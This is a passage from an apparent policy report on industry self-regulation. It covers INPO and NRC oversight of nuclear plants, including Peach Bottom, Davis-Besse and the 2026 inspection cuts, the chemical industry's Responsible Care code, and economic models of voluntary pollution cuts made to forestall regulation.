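*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the report of the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown order, but the NRC's own papers give a different cause. In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Stello (1988) told the commissioners that the order followed the agency's check of information it had received that month about the control room. The NRC drew the earlier failings it cited from its own inspections, reviews and fines. Pate,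 INPO's president, had good reason to claim some credit for INPO, but his letter supports the NRC's account and says that the General Electric engineers alerted the agency.

The evidence favours the engineers over INPO as the immediate cause of the order, though INPO may have had an indirect influence. Its criticism and the NRC's had pushed Philadelphia Electric to improve its operators' conduct, and the company hired the engineers for that purpose. If the engineers prompted the order, the company had kept its permission to operate for more than a year after receiving INPO's lowest grade, without fixing the problems behind it. If INPO prompted it, the industry could in effect get the government to act against one of its members, and a bad grade would carry a threat of closure.

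INPO had much more influence after the shutdown. By then the company was paying for replacement electricity and could not restart without the NRC's approval, so its board had reason to care what INPO thought of the recovery plan. Pate had been giving the executives much the same message since early 1986, but they left only after the shutdown order. This sequence fits Rees's view that peer pressure needs a regulator behind it. It does not prove that INPO forced the executives out, since the NRC had also found their plan inadequate.

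The NRC's meetings, letters and fines in 1985 and 1986 had also failed. These were the lower levels of an enforcement pyramid, and the company did not change enough until the agency reached the top. INPO's evaluators and the NRC's inspectors visited the plant many times without discovering how common the sleeping was, because much of the misconduct happened on the overnight shift and operators could stay awake when an inspector was present. In the inequality used earlier, the chance of detection, *d*, depended here on contractors who worked alongside the operators and were willing to report them.

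### Davis-Besse: the hole in the reactor head

At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the operator, the NRC and INPO all failed to catch a dangerous physical fault in time. In March 2002 workers discovered severe corrosion in the reactor's head, the heavy steel lid of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. Cooling water had leaked through a crack in one of the nozzles that carry the control rods through the head. Boric acid in the water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water inside.

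The NRC already knew that nozzles at similar reactors were cracking. In August 2001 it asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year or justify a delay. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its spring refuelling shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made this decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion and defended the decision as a judgement about safety. In a 2004 review, GAO found that the agency had underestimated the risk. NRC inspectors had seen boric acid deposits on the reactor head and air filters clogged with boric acid, but had not understood their significance. The agency had rated FirstEnergy a good performer during the years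 when the corrosion was probably developing.

If the inspector general was right, Davis-Besse shows how the cost of a severe sanction makes a regulator less willing to use it. The NRC had ordered Peach Bottom to shut down within a week of receiving evidence of misconduct. An order to close Davis-Besse would have been harder to defend, because the NRC had a statistical estimate of risk but no proof that the plant's reactor vessel head was damaged.

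David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, concluded that INPO had "failed repeatedly" (Lochbaum 2008). He argued that INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the NRC's must already have fallen below INPO's. If INPO could enforce its standards, he reasoned, companies would correct their decline before they broke the law. He listed Davis-Besse and seven other plants that had needed long shutdowns or recovery programmes.

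The list is good evidence that INPO sometimes fails, but it cannot show how often. A plant that INPO helps to recover before the NRC has to intervene never appears on the list, and outsiders cannot count these successes because INPO keeps its grades confidential. The argument also assumes that INPO's evaluators can see the decline. They can watch how a crew handles an emergency drill, but corrosion beneath a crust of boric acid is easier to miss.

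Lochbaum's criticism of INPO appeared in a published debate, in which Anthony Pietrangelo of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, objected that some of the problems Lochbaum raised were 30 years old. Lochbaum answered that old problems remain relevant as long as similar ones keep occurring, but agreed that plants were performing better than in the past and credited both the industry and the NRC. Lochbaum proposed tougher NRC enforcement against companies that could not or would not meet its standards, so the criticism of INPO is also an argument for a stronger backstop.

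FirstEnergy kept Davis-Besse closed for two years and later paid a fine of $5.45 million. In 2003 the NRC ordered regular inspections of reactor heads at plants of this type. In 2004 INPO published principles for safety culture, meaning the priority that managers and staff give to safety when it conflicts with production or cost. The NRC began to consider safety culture in its oversight in 2006.

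### Fewer inspections

Twenty years later the NRC decided to inspect plants less. Congress had told it in 2024 to make its oversight more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to remove unnecessary burdens. In February 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King 2026), by the agency's top staff official, proposed cutting direct inspection hours by 38%. At a typical site with two reactors, that would reduce them from about 2,012 a year to roughly 1,250.

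King based the proposal on the industry's record since 2000. The annual number of events that could have led to a severe accident had fallen by about 60%. Since 2020, reactors had averaged about half as many emergency shutdowns a year as in the first five years of the century. The number of more serious inspection findings had fallen by about 70%, although King attributed part of this to changes in how the NRC scored security problems and to improvements in equipment. King acknowledged that these trends could not show exactly how many hours of inspection a plant needs.

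The commissioners approved the cuts in March 2026 with some changes, which Herrera recorded in *Staff Requirements* (2026). The staff had wanted to drop a team inspection that examines how well companies find and correct their own problems, but the commissioners kept it and made it smaller and less frequent. They also approved a plan for plants to run the mock attacks that test their guards by 2028, while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The industry had asked for this in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025).

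The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had previously worked for a nuclear utility and at INPO. At a March 2026 conference (transcribed in the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026), Nieh said he was confident in the changes because of what the operators and INPO had achieved. Maria Korsnick, head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, added that the industry would keep checking things the regulator no longer examined.

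One commissioner was more cautious. In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) approved most of the proposal but wrote that its cumulative effect would be "greater reliance on licensees" to find and fix their own faults. Marzano feared the NRC would be slower to notice a decline in safety culture, and asked for a review of its agreement with INPO. The commissioners agreed to the review but scheduled it to follow an assessment due in December 2028, more than two and a half years after they approved the cuts.

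### When each body relies on the other

INPO and the NRC are most useful as separate checks. Suppose each has an independent 40% chance of finding a serious problem. Together they find 64% of such problems. If each does less because it trusts the other, and its chance falls to 20%, together they find only 36%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how two organisations can each reduce their effort for sensible reasons and together lose nearly half of the protection they provide.

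INPO has not announced any such cut. Its president, Robert Willard, said at the March conference that INPO now monitors plants continuously and shares much more with the NRC than it did 13 years ago. If so, the NRC may learn of a problem sooner even with fewer inspectors at the plant.

But INPO also depends on the NRC for authority. At Peach Bottom, INPO's advice did not bring about enough change until the NRC closed the plant. If the NRC now inspects less because the industry has performed well, it could weaken one of the causes of that performance. The effect may be small, because the NRC can still close a plant and King's proposal keeps at least two resident inspectors at every existing site. It would probably appear first at a company whose managers tend to resist INPO's advice.

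The NRC might also have difficulty detecting the effect. Fewer inspections tend to produce fewer findings, whether or not plants are safer. The NRC has also raised the threshold for recording minor problems, though companies must still correct them. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver expected this change to reduce the number of findings in the NRC's public reports. The NRC will therefore have to rely more on emergency shutdowns and equipment failures for its 2028 assessment, and these reveal problems only after something has gone wrong.

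Davis-Besse is a warning because the NRC rated its operator highly while the reactor head was corroding. King's plan leaves the inspection for leaks and cracks in the reactor's cooling system largely unchanged, but cuts the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion. King cited the industry's performance and a survey to justify this.

### The new reactor companies

The cuts apply only to the existing large reactors, whose owners all belong to INPO. Dozens of newer companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build much smaller reactors. The Department of Energy selected some of them for a pilot programme, and President Trump set a goal of starting test reactors by 4 July 2026. For *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) asked nine of these companies in April about INPO's programme for reactor suppliers and found only one that had joined.

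| Company | Position on INPO's programmes, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Natura Resources | Already in the supplier programme |
| Oklo | Hoped to join the supplier programme, possibly in 2026 |
| Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission, Last Energy | Called membership possible but made no commitment |
| Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy | Replied, but did not say whether they would join |
| Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics | Did not reply |

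The count may somewhat overstate how hostile the companies are to INPO. The supplier programme is for companies that design reactors and is separate from the membership that plant operators hold. Many of the new companies are years away from selling electricity. INPO told Camacho that it had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more reactor companies and begun talks with another five. INPO developed its methods around large conventional plants, so a company with a very small reactor has reason to ask which of them it needs.

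The established operators still have cause for concern, because an accident at a new company's reactor could turn the public and the government against all of them, and together they own more than 90 reactors. The new company has no such fleet, so its *L* in the inequality, the loss it would suffer from industry-wide regulation, is smaller. However, a start-up with a single design might not survive a ban on that design. The new companies could be the first to free-ride on the industry's reputation from outside INPO, though insurers that consult INPO's practices may discourage this.

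Aalo told Camacho it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because it did not yet understand how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. The NRC had not decided, and King's paper left open how much oversight the next generation of reactors would need and whether they would need resident inspectors at all. The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked the NRC to allow fewer resident inspectors, or none, at lower-risk advanced reactors.

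A second circular dependence could arise if new companies wait for the NRC's rules before deciding whether to join INPO, while the NRC writes lighter rules because it trusts the industry's safety culture. That culture developed among companies that INPO has evaluated for decades, and most of the newcomers have never run a reactor. The NRC has not proposed to judge them by the older companies' record, and it could justify lighter oversight on other grounds, such as the lower amount of radioactive material in a small reactor. If it does rely on the industry's safety culture, it will first need to know whether the new companies share that culture.

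The companies have since made quick progress. According to *Nuclear Energy Revival in Idaho?* (Haughey, 2026), a prototype from Antares sustained a nuclear chain reaction on 4 June, and Aalo and Valar had done the same by late July. None of the three was in INPO's supplier programme in April. By early November five new designs had sustained a chain reaction, according to POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026). *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad* (Patel, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy added 13 more projects to a related programme in August.

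These are test reactors, and a company needs the NRC's approval before it can run a commercial one. The NRC has made that step easier. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* describes a new rule that lets companies support their applications with data from government test programmes, though they must still meet the same safety requirements. In July the agency proposed a much larger rewrite of its licensing and oversight rules. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that Nieh hoped to bring the final version before the commissioners around the end of the year.

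The NRC is taking on this work with a less experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people the agency had lost were among its most senior, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. A regulator in this position is more likely to rely on INPO's expertise.

In a September 2026 letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, senior Democrats on the congressional committees that fund the NRC, questioned whether the agency had considered the combined effect of all these changes. They also asked what level of performance would lead it to restore a requirement it had removed. The commissioners' decision in March allows the staff to adjust inspections again after "a significant decline in safety performance" but does not specify how large the decline must be.

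## The chemical industry's Responsible Care code, which had no effective sanction

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes chemical executives who concluded after Bhopal, as nuclear operators had after Three Mile Island, that one company's accident could hurt all the others. Opinion polls supported this fear. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

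The industry responded with a code called Responsible Care, which began in Canada. According to Phillips, who later managed the programme, America's Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) adopted it in October 1988. Members ratified it a year later, and companies had to sign up to stay in the association.

The association also wanted to avoid government regulation. Its founders set it up in 1872 to protect members from harmful regulation, and by 1980 many managers felt that environmental officials were running their industry. Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, suggests that codes of this kind serve mainly to deflect regulation, but this one did not deflect all of it. Coglianese and Nash (2006) describe how the association worked on its own answer to chemical accidents while Congress was debating amendments to the Clean Air Act. Congress still required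 companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out what a catastrophic accident might look like and write a plan to prevent one.

### What the code asked for

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Some were quite specific. The Chemical Manufacturers' Association's *Responsible Care* lists 22 practices for process safety alone, including a safety review of every new plant before it starts up and an investigation of any incident that could have caused a fire, explosion or leak.

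The pollution code required companies to measure their releases, set goals and achieve "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but it did not specify how large the reduction should be. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each year, member companies assessed for themselves how far they had implemented each practice, and their chief executives signed the reports. At first there was no deadline, and only a consultant hired by the association saw individual companies' results. The association assured members in one publication that they could move "at the pace that's right for them".

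The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code. It had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote, and a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law discouraged harsher penalties. From 1996 the board gave one of its committees the names of companies that were slow to implement the code, and committee members contacted those companies. Nash heard that some companies resigned under this pressure, and they could then free-ride from outside the association.

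The Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could punish chemical companies for breaking the law, but breaching the code was not in itself illegal, and nothing in the code brought breaches to a regulator's attention. INPO, by contrast, had a regulator that could close a plant and an insurer that expected membership. In the earlier inequality, the industry's penalty *s* and the regulator's chance of acting *p* were both close to zero, and self-reporting kept the chance of detection *d* low. Only the collective threat remained, and it was weak for most companies because the industry had well over a thousand of them.

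### What happened to emissions

King and Lenox tested whether the code worked anyway. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of the toxic emissions that plants must report each year. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the code took effect. Only 130 companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

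Because chemicals differ greatly in toxicity, King and Lenox weighted each one by the size of spill that triggers an emergency response under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

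The companies that joined tended to be large, to concentrate on chemicals and to have well-known names. They also tended to be dirtier than comparable companies and to work in dirtier branches of the industry.

Between 1990 and 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members did. The gap was statistically significant in a simple comparison that controlled for size, focus and starting emissions. King and Lenox then used a fixed-effects model, which compares each company with itself over time and so removes lasting differences between companies. Members still improved more slowly, but the gap was no longer significant. This second test was weak because its estimate depended only on companies that joined or left during those years, and few did.

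King and Lenox also compared total emissions before and after the code began. After 1990, non-members increased their annual rate of improvement by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by only about two. The difference remained significant with fixed effects. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have shifted outside pressure onto non-members, or that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

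The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so members were improving. The safest conclusion is that joining the code brought no detectable benefit. The evidence that joining slowed companies' improvement is weaker, and King and Lenox advised caution about it.

Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because companies chose whether to join. If those that found pollution hardest to cut were the most eager to sign up, the code would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for what economists call instrumental variables, in this case influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. Suppose local officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean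 up a plant there, which gives Dow more reason to join the code. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nobody has pressed that plant to clean up.

In a simple comparison, members' plants emitted much more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than other plants. After the correction, the difference shrank to about 5% and was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In several versions of the analysis that let the effect vary over time, members' plants raised their pollution intensity by 7–9% relative to similar plants outside the code, though these estimates were significant only by a lenient test. Average pollution intensity was falling by about 6% a year, so that increase would cancel at least a year's progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later revised the study with a larger sample and estimated an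 average increase of about 15%.

Their method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. That is debatable for a company with a central engineering department, although their statistical checks did not reject it. They also had to use the number of employees as a rough substitute for output. Still, two research teams using different methods found no reduction in emissions that they could credit to the code.

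### Why a weak code attracts the wrong members

Adverse selection occurs when an offer appeals most to the people its maker least wants. For example, a health insurer that charges everyone the same price tends to attract the sick. A voluntary code can have the same problem if membership protects a company from criticism and nobody checks whether the company has earned that protection. The table gives hypothetical values in millions of dollars a year.

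| | Cleaner company | Dirtier company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of reduced outside pressure | 2 | 5 |
| Cost of filling in the forms | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from joining without checks | 1 | 4 |
| Cost of real compliance | 1.5 | 8 |
| Gain from joining if compliance is enforced | 0.5 | −3 |

Without checks, both companies join and the dirtier one gains more. If the association enforces the code, the dirtier company stays out, and outsiders can learn something useful from membership. But a trade association depends on its members' dues, so it has reason to prefer that both join.

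King and Lenox describe the result as a "smoke screen". Before a common code exists, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and campaigners or regulators can learn something from each response. Once careful and careless companies have all signed up to the same code, outsiders lose that information. A member that has an accident can also cite the code as proof that it followed accepted practice.

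Some evidence suggests that Responsible Care membership reduced government scrutiny. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned OSHA inspections than non-members, although their overall chance of an inspection did not fall. Planned inspections, unlike other types, do not respond to a plant's current performance, and those of members may also have been more lenient. A regulator may reasonably spend less time on safer companies, but membership alone did not show that a company was safer, because the association did not verify what members reported. The code seems to have weakened the government's role as a backstop in planned inspections.

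The code also seems to have calmed investors. Barnett and King studied 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and measured how the share prices of other companies in the same line of business changed after each one. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost those companies about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of the code, the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. Accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry once the code existed, but members benefited from this no more than non-members did.

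Responsible Care could succeed for the industry without reducing pollution partly because companies were using it to protect their shared reputation. A trade association can improve a reputation through plant tours and advertising as well as through cleaner plants. Lobster fishermen who stop overfishing, by contrast, are protecting the lobsters they all depend on.

### The case for the code

Defenders of Responsible Care argue that a code can change companies without punishing them. The industry's association held thousands of meetings where managers could learn from more advanced companies and feel embarrassed if they had fallen behind. Repeated meetings might also change what managers consider normal.

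Interviews at 16 mid-sized member companies, summarised by Nash, partly support this. Some managers said the code did little beyond making them document what they already did, while others called it a whole new way of thinking. All 16 companies had begun to audit the safety of the carriers that transported their chemicals, and almost all had involved more employees in relations with their neighbours. Emissions data would not capture either change. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the code raised pollution less, and sometimes slightly reduced it, at the dirtiest plants, which is a further hint of learning.

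The strongest evidence for the code concerns accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their slides for the project, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define an accident as an event that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. The researchers estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

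The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain. The larger estimate assumes that government pressure over pollution made companies more likely to join but did not itself affect accidents, yet such pressure might well have led companies to improve their management in general. Both estimates still favour the code, and there are good reasons why it might have worked better for safety than for emissions. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, so a company gains more from preventing one than from cutting legal emissions. The safety practices were also more concrete than a promise of ongoing reduction. The saving from defection, *c* in the inequality, was probably smaller for safety and may have been negative for some companies.

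### Outside auditors

By 2002 the association had decided that the code needed to change. Phillips lists several reasons. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and outsiders gave the programme little credit and wanted independent oversight. The law had also caught up with much of the code. In 1988, 87% of it went beyond legal requirements, but by 2002 only 25% did.

The association already offered an optional review, and about half the members had taken it by July 2000. According to Nash, the reviewers checked whether a company had a documented plan for, say, a transport accident, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could see it.

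Under the new rules, independent auditors had to certify each member's management system, at headquarters and at its plants, and members had to publish performance data. The proposal divided members. Opponents objected to the cost during a downturn and feared that paperwork would replace ethics. Some also argued that nobody had shown that management systems improve performance.

Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, welcomed the reform in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, writing that the industry had responded constructively to the research, had added a way to discipline companies that did not comply, and seemed to be getting better results. Later studies with more years of data did not confirm the better results. Certification became mandatory in 2005, so researchers could compare how members and non-members changed before and after that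 date. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

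These results do not prove that the audits were useless. If the code had already reduced accidents, certification had less left to improve. The law also now required most of what the code did, so non-members had to do much of it too. But the design of the audits makes the results unsurprising. An auditor could certify that a company had a system for setting emission goals without asking how ambitious the goals were. Certification raised the chance of detecting a missing procedure much more than the chance of detecting high emissions.

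The association still requires outside audits. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* reports that more than 150 companies took part in 2023 and that certain emissions and injury rates fell. Those figures are not compared with figures for companies outside the programme, so they cannot show what the code contributed.

Chemical distributors, which store and deliver the manufacturers' products, enforced their code more strictly. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors, so the distributors' own association wrote a code in 1991 and later made outside audits compulsory. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside reviewer, and nine more for refusing on-site audits after 1998. Nash attributes this strictness to the manufacturers, who were the distributors' customers and could take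 their business elsewhere if dissatisfied. This gave the association a commercial reason to enforce the code and its members a commercial reason to stay. When Nash wrote, nobody had measured whether the distributors had become safer.

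## Cutting pollution to forestall a law: American toxic releases and European car emissions

The chemical manufacturers hoped that Responsible Care would forestall stricter laws, and companies in other industries have adopted voluntary standards for the same reason. Economists have studied when this strategy benefits companies and whether it benefits the public.

### Why citizens may settle for less than a law

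Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that getting a law passed takes money and effort. People who want factories to pollute less must find out what the factories emit, agree on what to ask for, and lobby for it against the companies' own lobbying. They may therefore prefer a modest voluntary cut, which takes no effort on their part, to a larger one they have to campaign for.

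In the model, companies move first and choose how far to cut pollution. The cut is binding, perhaps because they have built it into new equipment. Citizens then decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the legislature sets a requirement that reflects what each has spent. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods. Because the companies can foresee all this, they look for the smallest cut that would make a campaign not worthwhile. Citizens stay at home when

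U(v) ≥ U(t) − k

Here *v* is the voluntary cut, *t* is the total cut citizens would get if they campaigned, *k* is the cost of the campaign, and *U* is the value citizens place on a cut of a given size.

Suppose citizens value each percentage point of reduction at $2 million, and each point costs the companies $1 million. If the companies do nothing, a $40 million campaign would win a law that cuts pollution by 50%, and the companies would spend $10 million opposing it. Now suppose the companies first cut pollution by 34%. A $36 million campaign could still raise the total to 52%, which would leave citizens with 104 − 36 = $68 million. But the voluntary cut is already worth 2 × 34 = $68 million to them, so they have no reason to campaign.

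| $ million, except the first row | Law after a campaign | Voluntary cut, no campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in pollution | 50% | 34% |
| Value of the cut to citizens | 100 | 68 |
| Citizens' campaign costs | 40 | 0 |
| Citizens' net gain | 60 | 68 |
| Companies' clean-up costs | 50 | 34 |
| Companies' lobbying costs | 10 | 0 |
| Companies' total cost | 60 | 34 |

Both sides are better off than under the law, even though pollution is higher. They save $50 million in campaigning and lobbying, which outweighs the $16 million net value of the further reduction the law would have brought. But people who would never have joined the campaign, such as children or those living downstream in another state, bear the extra pollution without sharing in the savings.

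Citizens gain in this example because a voluntary cut strengthens their position. A campaign would add to what the companies had already done, producing a larger total cut than if they had done nothing. Maxwell and colleagues prove that this holds as long as one side's lobbying does not greatly change how effective the other's is. If a voluntary programme makes legislators lose interest, companies can forestall a law with a much smaller cut. Suppose that after a token cut of 10%, a $40 million campaign could raise the total to only 30%. Campaigning would leave citizens with 60 − 40 = $20 million, the same as the token cut already gives them. They would therefore not campaign, and would get a third of what the law would have brought them. Maxwell and colleagues mention a report that Union Carbide had cited Responsible Care as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

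If organising a campaign would cost citizens more than any law would be worth to them, companies can safely do nothing. As campaigns become cheaper, companies have to offer larger pollution cuts to prevent them. But if campaigns become very cheap, the cuts needed to prevent one may cost more than fighting the law, and companies may stop making voluntary cuts. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that public funding for consumer groups could backfire.

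Maxwell and colleagues also find that companies forestall laws more easily when they can agree on a common cut in pollution. Companies that act separately make smaller cuts or none, because each can free-ride on the others' cuts. They conclude that competition law should let an industry coordinate its pollution cuts, though it rightly forbids the same companies to coordinate their prices.

### Bargaining over a law that may never pass

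Sometimes a regulator negotiates with the industry directly. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli model a regulator and a company that both know a law may follow if they fail to agree. They show that with a single company, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. How much pollution the agreement removes depends on how likely the law is and, as they explain in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), on which side has more bargaining power.

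Suppose the law has a 40% chance of passing and would require a 50% cut in pollution, which would cost the company $50 million. The company's expected cost is $20 million. If choosing its own methods lowers the cost of each percentage point from $1 million to $0.8 million, it will agree to a cut of up to 25%. A regulator that cares only about the size of the cut will accept anything above 20%, the average result of waiting for the law. Bargaining power decides where between 20% and 25% they settle. If the law's chance of passing doubles to 80%, the range rises to between 40% and 50%.

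In this example, the probability of the law matters much more than negotiating skill. A regulator with a weak threat may get only half of what the law would require, even if it negotiates very well. Segerson and Miceli find that a sufficiently likely law can produce the best possible level of pollution control, but does not guarantee it. Free-riding makes agreement less likely when several companies are involved, but Dawson and Segerson (2000) show in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* that the companies can still reach one.

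Glachant (2004) adds to the model that companies can lobby the legislature and that voluntary agreements usually have no legal force. An agreement then never achieves the ideal level of protection, but it can still do better than the law, because lobbying distorts the law too.

### Toxic releases and the membership of the Sierra Club

The Toxics Release Inventory, the federal database that King and Lenox used, begins in 1987, and the government first published the figures in 1989. Citizens could then easily learn what a local factory emitted, so the model predicts that companies should have made larger voluntary cuts. Releases fell quickly, by 38% to 51%, depending on the class of chemical. But nobody had collected comparable figures before 1987, so it is impossible to tell whether publication changed the trend.

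Maxwell and colleagues instead compared states' releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% in total between 1987 and 1992. They divided each state's releases by the value of goods shipped by the industries that emitted most of them. To measure the threat of regulation, they used the share of a state's population that belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two large environmental groups. Members care about pollution and are already organised, so a campaign should be easier to mount where there are more of them.

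States with more members had lower releases per dollar of goods. But environmentalists may prefer to live in clean states, so clean air might lead to higher membership rather than the reverse. To allow for this, Maxwell and colleagues predicted membership from other characteristics, such as education and voting. This correction works only if education and voting affect pollution solely through the variables in their model, which is doubtful. Educated voters may also elect officials who enforce existing rules more strictly, and Maxwell and colleagues accept that such enforcement could be part of the threat they measured. Pressure from investors could also have led companies to cut releases. Share prices fell when the first release figures came out, and the companies whose shares fell most later made larger cuts than others in their industries.

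The result therefore supports the idea that local political pressure reduces pollution, but it is weaker evidence that companies were trying to prevent a new law.

### The 33/50 programme

In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to reduce their releases of the same 17 chemicals. Its 33/50 programme aimed to cut national releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. The EPA invited about 10,000 companies, and nearly 1,300 joined. They faced no penalty for missing their targets or dropping out, and the EPA offered them only certificates, publicity and some technical help.

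The country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early, but the agency had chosen a baseline three years before the programme began. According to EPA figures in Prakash's *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures*, releases fell by 15.4% between 1988 and 1990, before any company could join, and by another 46.9% between 1990 and 1995. More than a quarter of the total fall of about 55% therefore came before the programme. Other reported chemicals fell by only 25.3% between 1990 and 1995, which suggests that releases of the 17 fell faster for some reason specific to them, though not necessarily because of the programme. Two of them were already due to be phased out under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

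Researchers disagree about how much the programme itself achieved. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, attributed the fall in releases between 1991 and 1995 to a trend independent of the programme. Their 2011 study, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, examined 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined. The 126 plants that had made their own commitments cut releases by 46.3%, and the others by 42.8%. After adjusting for differences between the plants, they found no reduction attributable to a plant's own commitment. But the other plants belonged to companies that had also promised cuts, so this comparison cannot show what would have happened if the companies had never joined.

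Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, compared companies that joined with companies that did not, and found a much more favourable result. They estimated that joining reduced releases by more than 45% of members' 1990 emissions, after correcting for the possibility that companies already planning cuts were more likely to join. Between 70% and 85% of the effect came in 1992, the first full year. Such large, early cuts could mean that companies had started reducing releases before they signed up. But between 1988 and 1990 members had cut their releases proportionally less than non-members, so they were not simply the companies that had already finished cleaning up.

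Innes and Sam also examined whether regulators treated members more leniently, although the EPA had stated that members would receive no relief from normal enforcement. Companies that had recently faced more inspections or an enforcement action were more likely to join. By 1995, membership had reduced inspections of a company's plants by 26% or 37%, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44%. The programme may therefore have depended heavily on existing laws. Companies could have joined to reduce enforcement against themselves as well as to prevent new rules for everyone.

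Such relief is risky if nobody verifies members' claims, as with Responsible Care. The EPA was better placed because it could at least check in the Toxics Release Inventory whether a member's reported releases were falling.

Innes and Sam also found some evidence of forestalling. Companies in states with more Sierra Club members were more likely to join and had lower releases, though the link to lower releases was statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

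### A threat that reaches companies outside the programme

Comparing members of a voluntary programme with non-members can miss the effect of a threatened law, because if every company fears the law, non-members may cut pollution too. A study of metal finishers, the mostly small businesses that plate and coat metal parts, tried to separate the effect of the threat from that of the programme.

In 1995 the EPA proposed limits on metal finishers' waste water, and in 2001 it proposed stricter ones. Meanwhile it launched the Strategic Goals Program, which asked the companies to go beyond the law in return for free advice and training. In *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009) followed 199 plants, 65 of them members. They studied air emissions, which often come from the same processes as the waste water. Average emissions fell by 49% between 1995 and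 2003. They found that the regulatory threat was associated with large cuts by both members and non-members. The voluntary programme added little or nothing over the whole period, although members made more progress than non-members in the later years.

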